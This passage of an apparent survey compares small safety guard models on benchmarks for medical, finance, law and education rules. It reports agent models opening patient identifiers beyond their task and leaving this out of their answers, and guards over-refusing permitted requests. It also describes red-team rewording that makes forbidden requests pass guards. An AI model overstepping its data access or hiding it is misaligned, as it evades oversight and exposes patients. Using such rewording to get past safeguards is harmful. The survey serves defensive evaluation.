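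COGNIT-Guard runs the word-frequency classifier first and sends uncertain prompts to Laya on a Huawei Ascend 910C, a data-centre accelerator with 64 GB of memory. In a live test of 130 prompts, it handled 123 on the CPU and sent seven (5.4%) to the accelerator. The CPU stage took 38.9 milliseconds per prompt, and transferring and checking a prompt on the accelerator added 50.6. Averaged over all 130 prompts, the total was 41.6 milliseconds per prompt.

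Laya alone took 21.8 milliseconds on the accelerator, about half as long as the cascade, but that figure excludes the 28.8-millisecond transfer. If every prompt needed the transfer, Laya alone would take 50.6 milliseconds, slightly longer than the cascade. Either way, the cascade's main benefit is that it leaves the accelerator free for other work about 95% of the time.

### Small encoders

Encoders are small networks that process a whole text at once and return scores. Unlike word counting, they take word order and context into account, but they don't generate text as a full language model does.

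| Guard | Parameters | Hardware | Time per check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, distilled | 66 million | Six-core desktop CPU | 24 ms | 77% recall, 10.3% false positives |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 0.5 billion | Six-core desktop CPU | 128 ms (8-bit) | 71% recall, 3.8% false positives |
| LEG large | 304 million | Nvidia H100 GPU | 15 ms | F1 0.877 familiar, 0.617–0.816 unfamiliar |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | Nvidia A100 GPU | 26–73 ms | Average F1 0.877 on prompts |
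| Laya in COGNIT-Guard | 322 million | Huawei Ascend 910C | 22 ms | 99% accuracy familiar, 65% unfamiliar |

The results come from different tests, so they don't rank the guards. Qwen2.5 is also a small language model rather than an encoder.

Only the first two rows give times on hardware that many offices already have. Cruz Filho and colleagues produced both models in August 2026 by distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled about 97,000 prompts, and the small models trained on its labels. The researchers tested the small models on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts that Llama Guard had not labelled.

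DistilBERT caught slightly more of the harmful prompts than its teacher, Llama Guard, which caught 74%, but it raised about twice as many false alarms (10.3% of harmless prompts against 4.8%). If 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, DistilBERT would catch three or four more than Llama Guard and raise about 540 more false alarms. The distilled Qwen model would catch about three fewer than Llama Guard and raise roughly 100 fewer false alarms. Many of the harmless test prompts resemble violations, so false alarm rates should be lower on everyday traffic.

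DistilBERT slowed only from 24 to 28 milliseconds when the researchers limited it to two virtual cores. A word-frequency model in the same study took about one millisecond but flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts. For a site with no GPU, DistilBERT looks like the best starting point if staff can handle the false alarms. If they can't, and users will tolerate an extra tenth of a second, Qwen is the better choice.

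#### GLiGuard and LEG

GLiGuard, from Fastino Labs, takes its categories as part of the input and scores them all in one pass. These can include 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. The *GLiGuard* paper reports that letting both the harm and jailbreak categories override the basic safety verdict raised F1 on HarmBench from 0.958 to 0.993, but lowered it on OpenAI's moderation set from 0.730 to 0.669.

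GLiGuard's developers report up to 16 times the throughput of Qwen3Guard 8B. Part of that gap may be due to how they ran the larger models. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard processed about 2.3 texts per second whether they sent one at a time or 16 together, which suggests that batching wasn't working. Uber's 30-billion-parameter model had a median latency of 19 to 25 milliseconds on a well-tuned server, about as fast as GLiGuard on short texts. GLiGuard's memory advantage is more certain, since its weights need only about 0.6 GB at 16 bits.

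GLiGuard is weaker on some replies from AI assistants. Its F1 on the XSTest responses was 0.743, compared with 0.947 for the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard. It did better than WildGuard on two of the other three response tests. Minko and colleagues found that their encoders also did clearly worse than large guards on responses and in languages other than English. An encoder may therefore be better suited to checking inputs than outputs.

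In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) describe LEG, a family of encoders with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters that classify prompts as safe or unsafe and mark the words behind each verdict. To create training data for the explanations, they asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. They used the words that appeared in both answers as the explanation, but only if the model gave the correct label both times.

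The marked words influence the verdict, so a reviewer can learn something from them. When the researchers hid the most important one in each prompt, the large model's F1 on one dataset fell from 0.878 to 0.661, and hiding three reduced it to 0.378. The result also suggests that LEG depends heavily on a few words, which might make it easier to evade with different wording.

After training on the WildGuardMix dataset, the large LEG model had an F1 of 0.877 on that dataset's test prompts, close to the 0.889 of the much larger WildGuard. Its F1 fell to 0.617 on ToxicChat, which it had not seen in training. The 22-million-parameter version's F1 fell from 0.833 to 0.476. Encoders handle unfamiliar prompts better than word counts do in these studies, but they still score much lower on them than on familiar ones.

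Some poor scores are due to the choice of classification threshold. The middle-sized LEG model trained on ToxicChat had 89.5% recall on that dataset but only 54% precision. Choosing a better threshold on separate data raised its F1 from about 0.69 to 0.75 without further training.

LEG and GLiGuard have no published CPU times to compare with DistilBERT's. If time grew in proportion to size, a 304-million-parameter encoder would need a little over 100 milliseconds on the same desktop. But Mamba, a smaller model than that, took 24 milliseconds on a GPU and 1.7 seconds on a CPU, because its fast method of processing text wasn't available on the CPU. A site should time the guard on its own machines before choosing it.

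### What 8-bit storage cost one guard

Quantisation is another way to fit a guard onto modest hardware, and Cruz Filho and colleagues measured its effect on their distilled Qwen model. At 8 bits, the model's macro-F1 across seven categories of harm fell from 0.503 to 0.467. They also used different software for the 8-bit version, so quantisation may not explain the whole drop.

Fedorov and colleagues trained their 4-bit Llama Guard with the rounding applied, and its F1 score in English did not drop. Cruz Filho's team instead rounded an already trained model.

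In the comparison of small guards above, Qwen's 71% recall and 3.8% false-positive rate come from the full-precision model, but its 128-millisecond latency comes from the 8-bit one. Blocking may have worsened less than the drop in macro-F1 suggests, because that score depends on naming the right category. An operator who wants the faster version would have to measure its recall and false-positive rate.

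## Medical questions and patient data

Small guard models can block nearly all the dangerous questions in a medical safety test, but a refusal alone may be the wrong reply to a patient in danger. The same models do much worse when the danger depends on the patient's record, such as when a doctor prescribes a common painkiller to someone with kidney disease.

### Dangerous questions in clinical language

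*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) introduced MedHarm, a benchmark of 1,100 harmful medical questions. Several frontier models drafted questions, and reviewers with medical backgrounds discarded those that were implausible, repetitive or too blatant and rewrote the rest. The final set has 110 questions in each of ten categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and drugs for suicide. About 40% are disguised as professional or forensic enquiries, so a filter can't rely on crude keywords.

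For comparison, the researchers took 1,000 harmless questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. They ran each guard as an input filter. The last column of the table applies the results to 10,000 questions, 100 of them harmful.

| Guard | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked | False alarms in 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 6.4% or 7.4% | 634 or 733 |
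| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 1.3% or 5.3% | 129 or 525 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% | 376 |
| OpenAI moderation (hosted) | 46.0% | 0.1% or 0.2% | 10 or 20 |

Where the table shows two rates, the lower comes from the paper's appendix and the higher from its main results, with no explanation for the difference. The difference matters most for ShieldGemma, which looks far better than Llama Guard at the lower rate but only slightly better at the higher. The paper also lists ShieldGemma's blocks as 1,044 out of 1,100 (94.9%), but the paper's other results fit 98.5% better.

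OpenAI's service rarely blocked a harmless question but let through more than half of the harmful ones. Li and colleagues suspect that its training data contain too few disguised medical requests.

The design of the test probably explains some of the small guards' high recall. Microsoft's engineers found that the same 1B Llama Guard missed 19% of openly malicious agent tasks. As in *TRACE*, MedHarm's harmful and harmless questions come from different sources and differ in style. Exam questions usually describe a case and ask for a diagnosis or treatment, which few people seeking a poison would do. Real staff questions can be harder to distinguish from harmful ones. Llama Guard blocked one about which drugs relieve breathing distress at the end of life, an ordinary question in palliative care.

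### What a refusal leaves out

Li and colleagues also measured safe helpfulness by having GPT-5-mini score each answer from 0 to 1. An answer scores 1 if it leaves out harmful details and still offers useful, clinically appropriate guidance, such as a general safety principle and advice to see a doctor. A bare block scores 0 because it contains no guidance.

The next table shows the share of unsafe answers and the average helpfulness score for three assistants.

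| Assistant | No guard | With Llama Guard 3 1B | With OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% unsafe, 96.2% helpful | 0.1% unsafe, 1.3% helpful | 1.6% unsafe, 50.8% helpful |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% unsafe, 81.3% helpful | 0.1% unsafe, 1.3% helpful | 18.5% unsafe, 37.2% helpful |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8% unsafe, 37.6% helpful | 0.1% unsafe, 1.3% helpful | 34.0% unsafe, 19.7% helpful |

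Without a guard, Llama 3.1 gave about 18 unsafe answers to the 1,100 questions. Llama Guard cut that to about one by blocking all but 15 of the questions, which also removed nearly all of the model's safe advice. OpenBioLLM, a model fine-tuned for medicine, answered most of the questions unsafely. The same guard prevented about 680 of its unsafe answers, with a much smaller loss of useful advice.

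A hospital might well prefer a medical model as its assistant, so it should test that model before choosing a guardrail. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of the questions, compared with 1.6% for the original. Not all medical training has this effect, as another medical version gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%.

OpenAI's filter blocked 46% of the questions but removed only about a tenth of Qwen's unsafe answers and none of Llama's. It seems to have blocked mostly questions that these two models already answered safely.

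The helpfulness scores are less certain than the counts of blocked questions. GPT-5-mini's labels for whether an answer was unsafe matched human labels on 91% of a 200-question sample, but the researchers report no such check for helpfulness. Their separate score for refusal quality also looks too high. Under their rules, a refusal without an explanation gets half marks, yet systems that blocked almost everything scored nearly 100%.

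The loss of guidance could be serious for some patients. A fifth of MedHarm's questions concern overdoses or drugs for suicide, and a person who asks one may be at immediate risk. A message that only says the assistant can't help gives that person no emergency number and no reason to contact anyone. Very little is lost when someone planning to poison a relative gets the same message.

A hospital could therefore base the reply on the category of harm. If the guard flags self-harm, the system could show a crisis line and alert staff. If the assistant's answers are as cautious as Llama 3.1's, the system could check the answer rather than block the question, which would keep most of the safe advice. Li and colleagues tested neither arrangement.

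### Rules written for a hospital

Many problems in a hospital assistant fall outside the usual categories of harm. *A Health-Focused Risk Taxonomy for AI* (Hewitt, Al Tamimi and colleagues, 2025) lists eight categories of risk for an assistant that helps cancer patients prepare for treatment. The list includes bad medical advice, privacy violations, lack of emotional support, and encouraging patients to rely too much on AI. It is based on 17 published sources and discussions with seven experts in fields such as oncology, dietetics and physiotherapy.

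The researchers gave this list to six small guards without training them on it. Granite Guardian 8B recognised 75% of the violations, and none of the others recognised more than 25%. But the test had only eight prompts, one per category, so 75% is six prompts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%. All the prompts were harmful, so the test didn't measure false alarms.

Granite missed the prompts for lack of emotional support and lack of context awareness. Both categories mainly describe a poor reply from the assistant, but the researchers tested user messages, so the misses may be weak evidence of how well Granite would check replies. Speed was a bigger obstacle, as Granite 8B averaged 34 seconds per check on an ordinary laptop processor. The 1B Llama Guard took two seconds but recognised only one of the eight violations.

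Hewitt and colleagues also point out that Llama Guard's self-harm policy requires replies to include sources of support for people who express intent to harm themselves. By that standard, blocking a message without offering such sources is inappropriate.

Training on a hospital's own rules may work better than supplying them in a prompt. Broyde and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, fine-tuned BGE-Large, an encoder with 335 million parameters, to enforce four rules for an invented healthcare company. The assistant had to keep patient identifiers private, avoid diagnoses and prescriptions, write at a ten-year-old's reading level, and not join in criticism of the clinic. The encoder classified 98.9% of 1,000 texts correctly, against 99.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a hosted judge that received the rules in its prompt. The difference, 11 errors against eight, is too small to rank them.

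The encoder took 39 milliseconds on a recent MacBook Pro, while the hosted judge took 569 over the internet. Many busy hospital servers lack comparable graphics hardware, so the encoder could take longer there.

Unlike MedHarm, this test paired every violation with an acceptable text of the same length on the same topic, so the encoder couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic. But another Gemini model wrote all the texts, from only 50 clinical scenarios. Broyde and Joshi don't mention keeping the training and test scenarios separate, so the encoder may have trained on texts very similar to those in the test. Real messages would probably be harder to classify.

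Their results also show which checks need a trained model. For spotting names, dates and record numbers, a simple word-based classifier was right 99.7% of the time and took 0.16 milliseconds. Judging medical ethics was much harder. BGE-Large without fine-tuning caught 78.7% of unethical requests with false alarms held to 5%. That fell to 52.5% after the researchers banned giveaway words such as "fake" and "bypass" from both the ethical and unethical text.

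Broyde and Joshi propose sending uncertain cases, which made up between 1.9% and 6.2% of prompts in their tests, to the hosted judge. A hospital that can't let any patient text leave would need a second judge on site. In the system described in *CareGuardAI* (2026), compressed copies of Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B do the checking without any outside service, but OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini writes the answers, so patients' questions still leave the site.

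### When the danger depends on the patient

A 400 mg dose of ibuprofen is fine for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with damaged kidneys or someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A guard that sees only the prescription cannot determine whether the dose is safe for the patient. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether guards can use the patient's record to make this judgement.

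The benchmark has 5,001 invented cases covering 87 common drugs. Claude wrote them from drug reference documents, and five medical students checked about a tenth of them. Each case combines a prescription with a 20-field patient profile. The guard has to classify the prescription as safe or unsafe for that patient and, if it is unsafe, identify the hazards from a list of 17, such as drug interactions, allergies and kidney problems. About half the safe cases contain something that looks risky but isn't, so a guard that flags every abnormal test result will raise many false alarms.

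Without special training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was right in 79.6% of the 729 test cases. Deleting the patient's profile raised this to 81.4%, so the profile had not improved the guard's accuracy.

The researchers then trained guards on written explanations that link each hazard to a field in the profile. In a second stage, the guards learned to write down the evidence for each hazard in turn before deciding. After both stages, Qwen3Guard was right in 93.0% of cases involving drugs that had not appeared in its training. Its accuracy fell to 78.0% when the researchers deleted the profile, so it had learned to use the profile.

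The improvement seems to come from having the model write the check itself. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 24.6% to 17.1%. When the researchers put a finished check in the prompt instead, the rate was 24.9%.

Most of these gains disappeared on data from real patients. Khosravi and colleagues used three sources: FAERS, which collects US reports of suspected side effects; NHANES, a US health survey; and MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records. They also used DDInter, a database of drug interactions, but matched every pair of drugs with the same invented healthy patient.

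The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of safe cases passed. A guard that flags everything scores 50%. The last two columns cover only the three sources with real patients.

| Model | FAERS | NHANES | MIMIC-IV | DDInter | Safe cases flagged | Main hazard identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, untrained | 72.0% | 70.0% | 69.8% | 68.4% | 43–55% | 6% |
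| Qwen3Guard 8B, first stage | 53.5% | 55.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 83–95% | 89% |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 71.7% | 70.8% | 65.6% | 54.4% | 38–59% | 4% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with rewards | 61.3% | 60.5% | 54.2% | 52.0% | 71–90% | 88% |
| MedGemma 4B, untrained | 50.4% | 52.5% | 52.1% | 64.2% | 92–96% | 92% |

The untrained Qwen models were better than the trained ones at classifying prescriptions as safe or unsafe, but they almost never identified the hazard. A pharmacist who received a warning from them would have to search the whole record for the reason. The trained models usually identified the hazard but also flagged most safe prescriptions, so staff would soon learn to ignore their warnings.

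The correct identifications are less impressive than they look because the models flagged several hazards per case. The trained Qwen3Guard flagged an average of three hazards per unsafe case, and only about a third of its flags matched the labels. MedGemma, Google's medical model, identified the main hazard most often without any extra training, but it flagged 5.5 hazards per case. Some of the extra flags may be right, because the labels cover only the most important hazards.

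The invented profiles probably caused part of the problem. Khosravi and colleagues suggest that the profiles were so simple that the models learned to treat any detail as a sign of risk. Real records also lack values for many of the 20 fields. Some cases counted as safe may not have been, since every patient in FAERS had a suspected side effect. The researchers therefore treat the false-positive rates as upper limits.

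MedGuardBench labels its real-patient cases with fixed rules, based on sources such as the interaction database and a standard list of drugs that are risky for older people. A hospital with well-organised records could run those rules directly and avoid the guards' mistakes. A language model would be more useful where the key fact appears only in a doctor's free-text notes, which MedGuardBench doesn't test.

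### Finding the urgent messages

Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, describe a method for getting urgent messages to a person quickly instead of blocking them. They developed it with oncologists, using 79,658 searches from the website of a Czech cancer institute. The institute has not deployed it to patients.

An embedding model first turns a text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers had a language model rewrite harmless searches as urgent ones on the same topic, then averaged the differences between the original and rewritten searches' numbers to get a direction from harmless to urgent. To score a new message, the software multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. This method, which the researchers call a probe, generates no text, so it processed about 30 times as many messages as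 gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in the same time.

Two oncologists graded 200 messages from 0 to 2 for medical and psychological urgency. A medical grade of 1 means the patient should contact a doctor, and 2 means they should call an ambulance. The next table shows how well each system agreed with the final grades on the 90 real searches in the set. The measure, weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises an error of two grades four times as heavily as an error of one.

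| System | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| The two oncologists with each other | 0.78 | 0.96 |

With so few messages, the gaps between the probe and the two open models could be due to chance. The probe also had an advantage because the researchers chose its best version using the same messages.

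The best medical score came from a Google embedding model that runs only on Google's servers. A hospital could instead use the open Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which scored 0.61 and also had the best psychological score. Its weights take up about 16 GB at 16 bits. A hospital that already uses an embedding model to search its documents could run the probe on that model.

For a hospital, missed emergencies matter more than average agreement. Among 28 real searches that GPT-5.4 had labelled as emergencies, the probe missed none, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed eight. With its reasoning effort raised to medium, the safeguard model missed 12 and took 7.0 seconds per message instead of 2.9. On the nine emergencies that the oncologists had confirmed, the probe missed none and the safeguard model missed one. However, zero misses in 28 searches is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%.

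The probe also escalated 19.5% of harmless searches, while the safeguard model escalated none. The 28 emergencies came from about 10,000 searches that GPT-5.4 had picked out as likely to be urgent or sensitive. If a hospital's messages contained the same proportion of emergencies and the rest were harmless, the probe would send staff about 1,900 false alerts per 10,000 messages. Raising the probe's threshold would reduce that number but could cause it to miss emergencies.

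Nobody yet knows how well the probe recognises real patients who are thinking of suicide. The researchers found only two suicidal searches in the logs, and a language model wrote about 97% of the suicidal messages in the evaluation pool.

### Who may open the record

An AI agent with access to patient records can look up a patient's name and address without needing them, then leave them out of its answer. A guardrail that checks only the answer would not detect this. In *Accessed, never disclosed* (November 2026), Lee, Banerjee and Lee measured how often this happens. They planted traceable fake identifiers in 100 invented patient records and asked five models to do tasks that don't require knowing who the patient is, such as assessing kidney function.

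Claude Opus 4.8 never looked up the identifiers for these tasks, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus sometimes did, even under the strictest written policy. Under that policy, between 48% and 93% of their unnecessary lookups were not visible in the answer. Across all the policies, the most effective way to cause a lookup was an unsupported claim that someone had approved every lookup.

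Lee and colleagues then tested three gates, which approve or block each lookup. They ran all three on the same 5,188 lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed, of which 1,356 were unnecessary and 3,832 were needed.

| Gate | Size | Hosting | Unnecessary lookups allowed | Needed lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Large, exact size not stated | Outside provider | 12 (0.9%) | 48 (1.3%) |
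| Claude Opus 4.8 | Large, exact size not stated | Anthropic | 0 | 22 (0.6%) |
| Fixed rule | No model | Can run anywhere | 0 | 0 |

None of the gates is a small guard model running on a hospital's own hardware. DeepSeek V4 Pro has open weights, but the researchers ran it through an outside service. The two model gates didn't receive the identifiers, but they received the user's request and the agent's reasoning, which might contain private details in a real hospital.

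The rule scored perfectly because it was given the researchers' own label for each task, needed or not needed. The two models received the same criterion in words, so their results are also close to the best a hospital could expect. A hospital that knows which task an agent is doing can use such a rule with very little computing power. It could also withhold the lookup tool from agents that never need it. A model is useful only when the software has to work out the task from free text.

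Evidence on whether a smaller open model could do that job comes from outside medicine. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on the same action with and without valid permission, such as a refund before and after a manager withdrew an employee's authority. Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of 80 forbidden actions, as expected from a model trained to recognise harmful content. Gpt-oss-safeguard and the general model Qwen3.5-27B made no mistakes on these cases.

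The two models performed differently on a harder test of 1,215 requests from real access-control systems. Gpt-oss-safeguard refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests (23%), while Qwen3.5-27B refused ten and wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests. In a hospital, a wrongful refusal could keep a doctor from a record during treatment. Qwen3.5-27B's weights need about 54 GB at 16 bits, so it would fit on one 80 GB card but leave little room for the assistant.

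A system cut off from the internet still needs such a gate. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a pilot that used separated networks, firewall rules and constant checks of the isolation to keep patient data inside the hospital. Those measures stop data from leaving, but an agent inside the network could still open a record it doesn't need.

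## Guardrails tested on rules from finance, law and education

Banks, law firms and universities, like hospitals, have rules that general lists of harm leave out. A student who asks for exam answers, or a trader who asks what another client is buying, may use polite language. On a 2025 benchmark of such rules, Microsoft's hosted moderation service caught almost no violations. IBM's open 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian model scored higher in finance, law and education than any hosted service in the test.

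Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the *GUARDSET-X* benchmark from more than 150 policy documents. They first released it in June 2025 as Poly-Guard, a name easily confused with that of the PolyGuard guard models in *TRACE*. It covers social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code, cybersecurity and general regulation. The published counts add up to about 142,600 test items, of which 59% concern social media.

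### From a rule to a test item

| Domain | Where the rules come from | Rules | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Five bodies, including the OECD, the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees US brokers | 706 | 12,854 |
| Law | Five US bar associations and two court bodies | 200 | 3,658 |
| Education | Nine bodies, including UNESCO and California State University | 150 | 9,270 |

A software agent collects the documents, and a language model extracts each prohibition as a separate rule. For education, a model with few safety restrictions then writes messages that break the rule, some openly and some subtly. A second prompt produces a slightly edited version that keeps the subject but reverses the intent, so a guard has to flag the original and pass the edited version. For example, a request for an essay to hand in as one's own work might become a request to explain why handing it in would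 be plagiarism.

In finance and law, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote five forbidden and five acceptable requests for each rule. Kang and colleagues then had the forbidden ones reworded to sound well-meaning, for instance by adding that the request would be good for society. They also collected o4-mini's replies and discarded refusals. Half the items are unsafe, so o4-mini must have answered at least 82% of the forbidden finance requests. Either the rewording hid the violations well, or some reworded requests no longer broke the rule.

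The finance and law items cover a narrower set of rules than their sources suggest. Kang and colleagues told the model to look for deliberate misuse, such as money laundering or forged evidence, and to skip routine compliance. This excluded customer identity checks and suitability disclosures in finance, and billing ethics in law. The finance documents are reports and guidance from public bodies, not any particular bank's rulebook.

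### Local guards against hosted services

The next table gives F1, with recall in brackets.

| Guard | Hosting | Finance | Law | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | Local | 90.4% (86.0%) | 80.2% (74.3%) | 80.0% (84.4%) |
| WildGuard | Local | 86.5% (77.1%) | 76.4% (63.8%) | 69.4% (65.2%) |
| MD-Judge 2 | Local | 76.9% (62.8%) | 65.6% (49.7%) | 77.9% (68.0%) |
| Llama Guard 2 | Local | 64.6% (82.8%) | 62.2% (86.6%) | 44.7% (31.4%) |
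| GPT-4o as judge | Hosted | 85.9% (75.6%) | 71.0% (55.7%) | 62.9% (51.7%) |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | Hosted | 64.1% (53.0%) | 46.0% (33.1%) | 56.7% (43.9%) |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Hosted | 16.6% (9.1%) | 8.9% (4.8%) | 6.7% (3.7%) |
| Azure Content Safety | Hosted | 0% (0%) | 0.6% (0.3%) | 3.3% (1.8%) |

All the open models in the study can run on a single Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU.

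A guard that flagged every item would get an F1 of 66.7% on this evenly split benchmark. Llama Guard 2 scored lower than that in finance and law despite its high recall, so it must have also flagged a large share of the safe requests. Bedrock had a similar F1 in finance, but because it missed nearly half the violations.

The results for California State University show both false positives and false negatives. They cover 23 rules and 1,440 items, and each figure is an average over six risk categories. The last column applies the false-positive rate to 10,000 messages, 100 of which break a rule.

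| Guard | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge 2 | 87.5% | 83.5% | 6.8% | 670 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 83.2% | 90.8% | 27.4% | 2,710 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 82.2% | 77.5% | 6.7% | 660 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 71.6% | 59.5% | 4.6% | 455 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 67.3% | 53.3% | 1.7% | 170 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46.5% | 43.9% | 45.1% | 4,460 |
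| Azure Content Safety | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |

Azure's figures are consistent with it catching two of 720 violations. Bedrock has a higher F1 than Llama Guard 2, but a university might still prefer Llama Guard 2, which runs locally, because Bedrock would catch six more violations in 10,000 messages and raise about 290 more false alarms. At this rate, Granite Guardian would raise more alarms than most universities could handle, although ordinary student messages should cause fewer.

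Llama Guard 3 1B did no better than chance, flagging safe messages about as often as unsafe ones. Microsoft's engineers measured a false-positive rate of 0.61% for the same model, so a problem in Kang and colleagues' set-up seems more likely than a real weakness of this kind. This result also undermines one of their main findings, that small guards can beat larger ones. They cite an average F1 of 48.5% for the 1B model and 42.3% for the 8B model, but random flagging would score 50%.

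### Why a hosted service can miss nearly everything

Exam cheating fits none of Azure's four categories (sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm), so the service can miss every case while working as designed.

The human resources results show the same effect within one guard. Google's ShieldGemma 9B has a category for harassment, and its F1 was 84.3% on ByteDance's rules about harassment and workplace conduct but zero on the company's rules about corruption, data protection and working hours.

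Azure also scored poorly on Instagram's rules against harassing protected groups, which overlap with its hate category, so missing categories don't explain all of its results. Its F1 on these rules was 33.2%, compared with 85.9% for ShieldGemma 9B. Azure's default severity cut-off may have let milder or more indirect examples through. Kang and colleagues ran every guard with its default settings, so their figures don't show how well a hosted service could perform once an organisation had configured it.

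### Bloomberg's test on financial requests

Local guards did much worse when people wrote the requests. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) held four events where specialists in finance, security and AI tried to make Bloomberg's question-answering systems misbehave. Trained annotators labelled 5,898 of the 10,400 requests as unsafe under a list of risks written for investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. The researchers also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guard should flag.

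They ran each guard with its own categories and then again with Bloomberg's categories added to the prompt.

| Guard | Recall, own categories | False positives | Recall, expanded | False positives, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| NVIDIA AEGIS | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10% | 0% | 35% | 32.8% |
| Llama Guard (original) | 7% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

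Adding categories to the prompt hardly helped Llama Guard 3. It helped ShieldGemma catch more unsafe requests, but with more false alarms than a business would accept. If 1% of requests were unsafe, ShieldGemma would raise about 130 extra false alarms for each extra unsafe request it caught. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes these guards rely on the categories they learned, so new text in the prompt has little effect.

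More than a quarter of the unsafe requests were jailbreaks or prompt injections, which Meta covers with a separate model, so some of the misses are less serious than they look. But Llama Guard 3 also did badly on familiar subjects. Its F1 on requests about violence, weapons, drugs and self-harm was 34%, while Meta reports 94% on its own test. All the guards had even more trouble with the systems' answers, which tend to be long and subtle. Llama Guard 3 caught 12% of the unsafe answers.

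### A request that only a bank would refuse

Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a client asking a bank's assistant, "What is XYZ Capital asking about today?" They class the question as misconduct because the answer would tell one market participant what another is doing.

The message fits none of Azure's four categories. It doesn't mention weapons or drugs, and nothing in it resembles a plan for a crime. A privacy rule about personal data doesn't apply either, because XYZ Capital is a company. A guard with a general list of harms should label the message safe, which is the correct label under that list.

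The bank needs its own rule, such as "Do not reveal one client's questions, orders or holdings to another." Even that may not be enough, because the same request is probably a normal part of the job for someone who manages XYZ Capital's account. The bank therefore has to tell the guardrail who is asking or block access to the records separately.

The question "Should I buy SPY today?", about a fund that tracks the US stock market, comes closer to fitting a general hazard category. Llama Guard 3 follows a public list of hazards that includes specialised advice, but the list's guidelines allow an assistant to give financial advice with a disclaimer. A disclaimer may not satisfy the rules for a regulated firm. Almost every guard in Bloomberg's test let the question through, and the expanded ShieldGemma was the notable exception.

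### What newer tests found

Newer tests use different rules, so their scores can't simply replace the 2025 ones. In *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), models decide whether real cases comply with laws and company policies. WildGuard had a macro-F1 of 38.4% and Llama Guard 3 8B had 28.2%. If permitted and prohibited cases were equally common, a guard that labeled every case as permitted would score 33%. GLM-4.5, a much larger general model, scored 89.6% on company policies and 93.7% on major laws. Models did especially well on European financial regulations and worst on bias and discrimination in education.

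WildGuard's F1 was 86.5% on Kang and colleagues' finance items, which are mostly about fraud and other deliberate crimes. It can probably detect those from its general training, whereas many compliance questions depend on the terms of a particular rule.

Specialist vocabulary is another obstacle. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard for finance, medicine and law, along with a test of 2,275 expert-labelled items. The paper gives the example of "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, often one pledged against a loan. A general guard may miss a request to deceive someone about a haircut because it doesn't recognise this meaning.

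*FinGuard* (2026) describes a way to train a guard from policy documents without labelled examples. One model writes requests based on the rules while the guard learns to judge those requests. Its developers tried the method on ten policy documents from new sources, using only the rules on consumer rights. On 100 unsafe requests written by three financial experts, F1 rose from 68.4% to 93.6%.

Because all 100 requests were unsafe, those scores correspond to 52 requests caught before the extra training and 88 after it. That is a large gain, but without safe requests, the test could not show whether false alarms rose too. In a separate example, someone asked for help with changes that would quietly weaken a payment system's risk controls and insisted that this was "not trying to bypass compliance". FinGuard flagged the request, while Qwen3Guard 8B and the far larger general model Qwen3.5-397B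 accepted it.

### Singapore's locally trained guard

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, trained a guard for Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Guards made elsewhere often miss its slang. Foo and Khoo (2024) reported in *LionGuard* that the first version beat widely used moderation services by 14% at separating safe from unsafe Singlish text.

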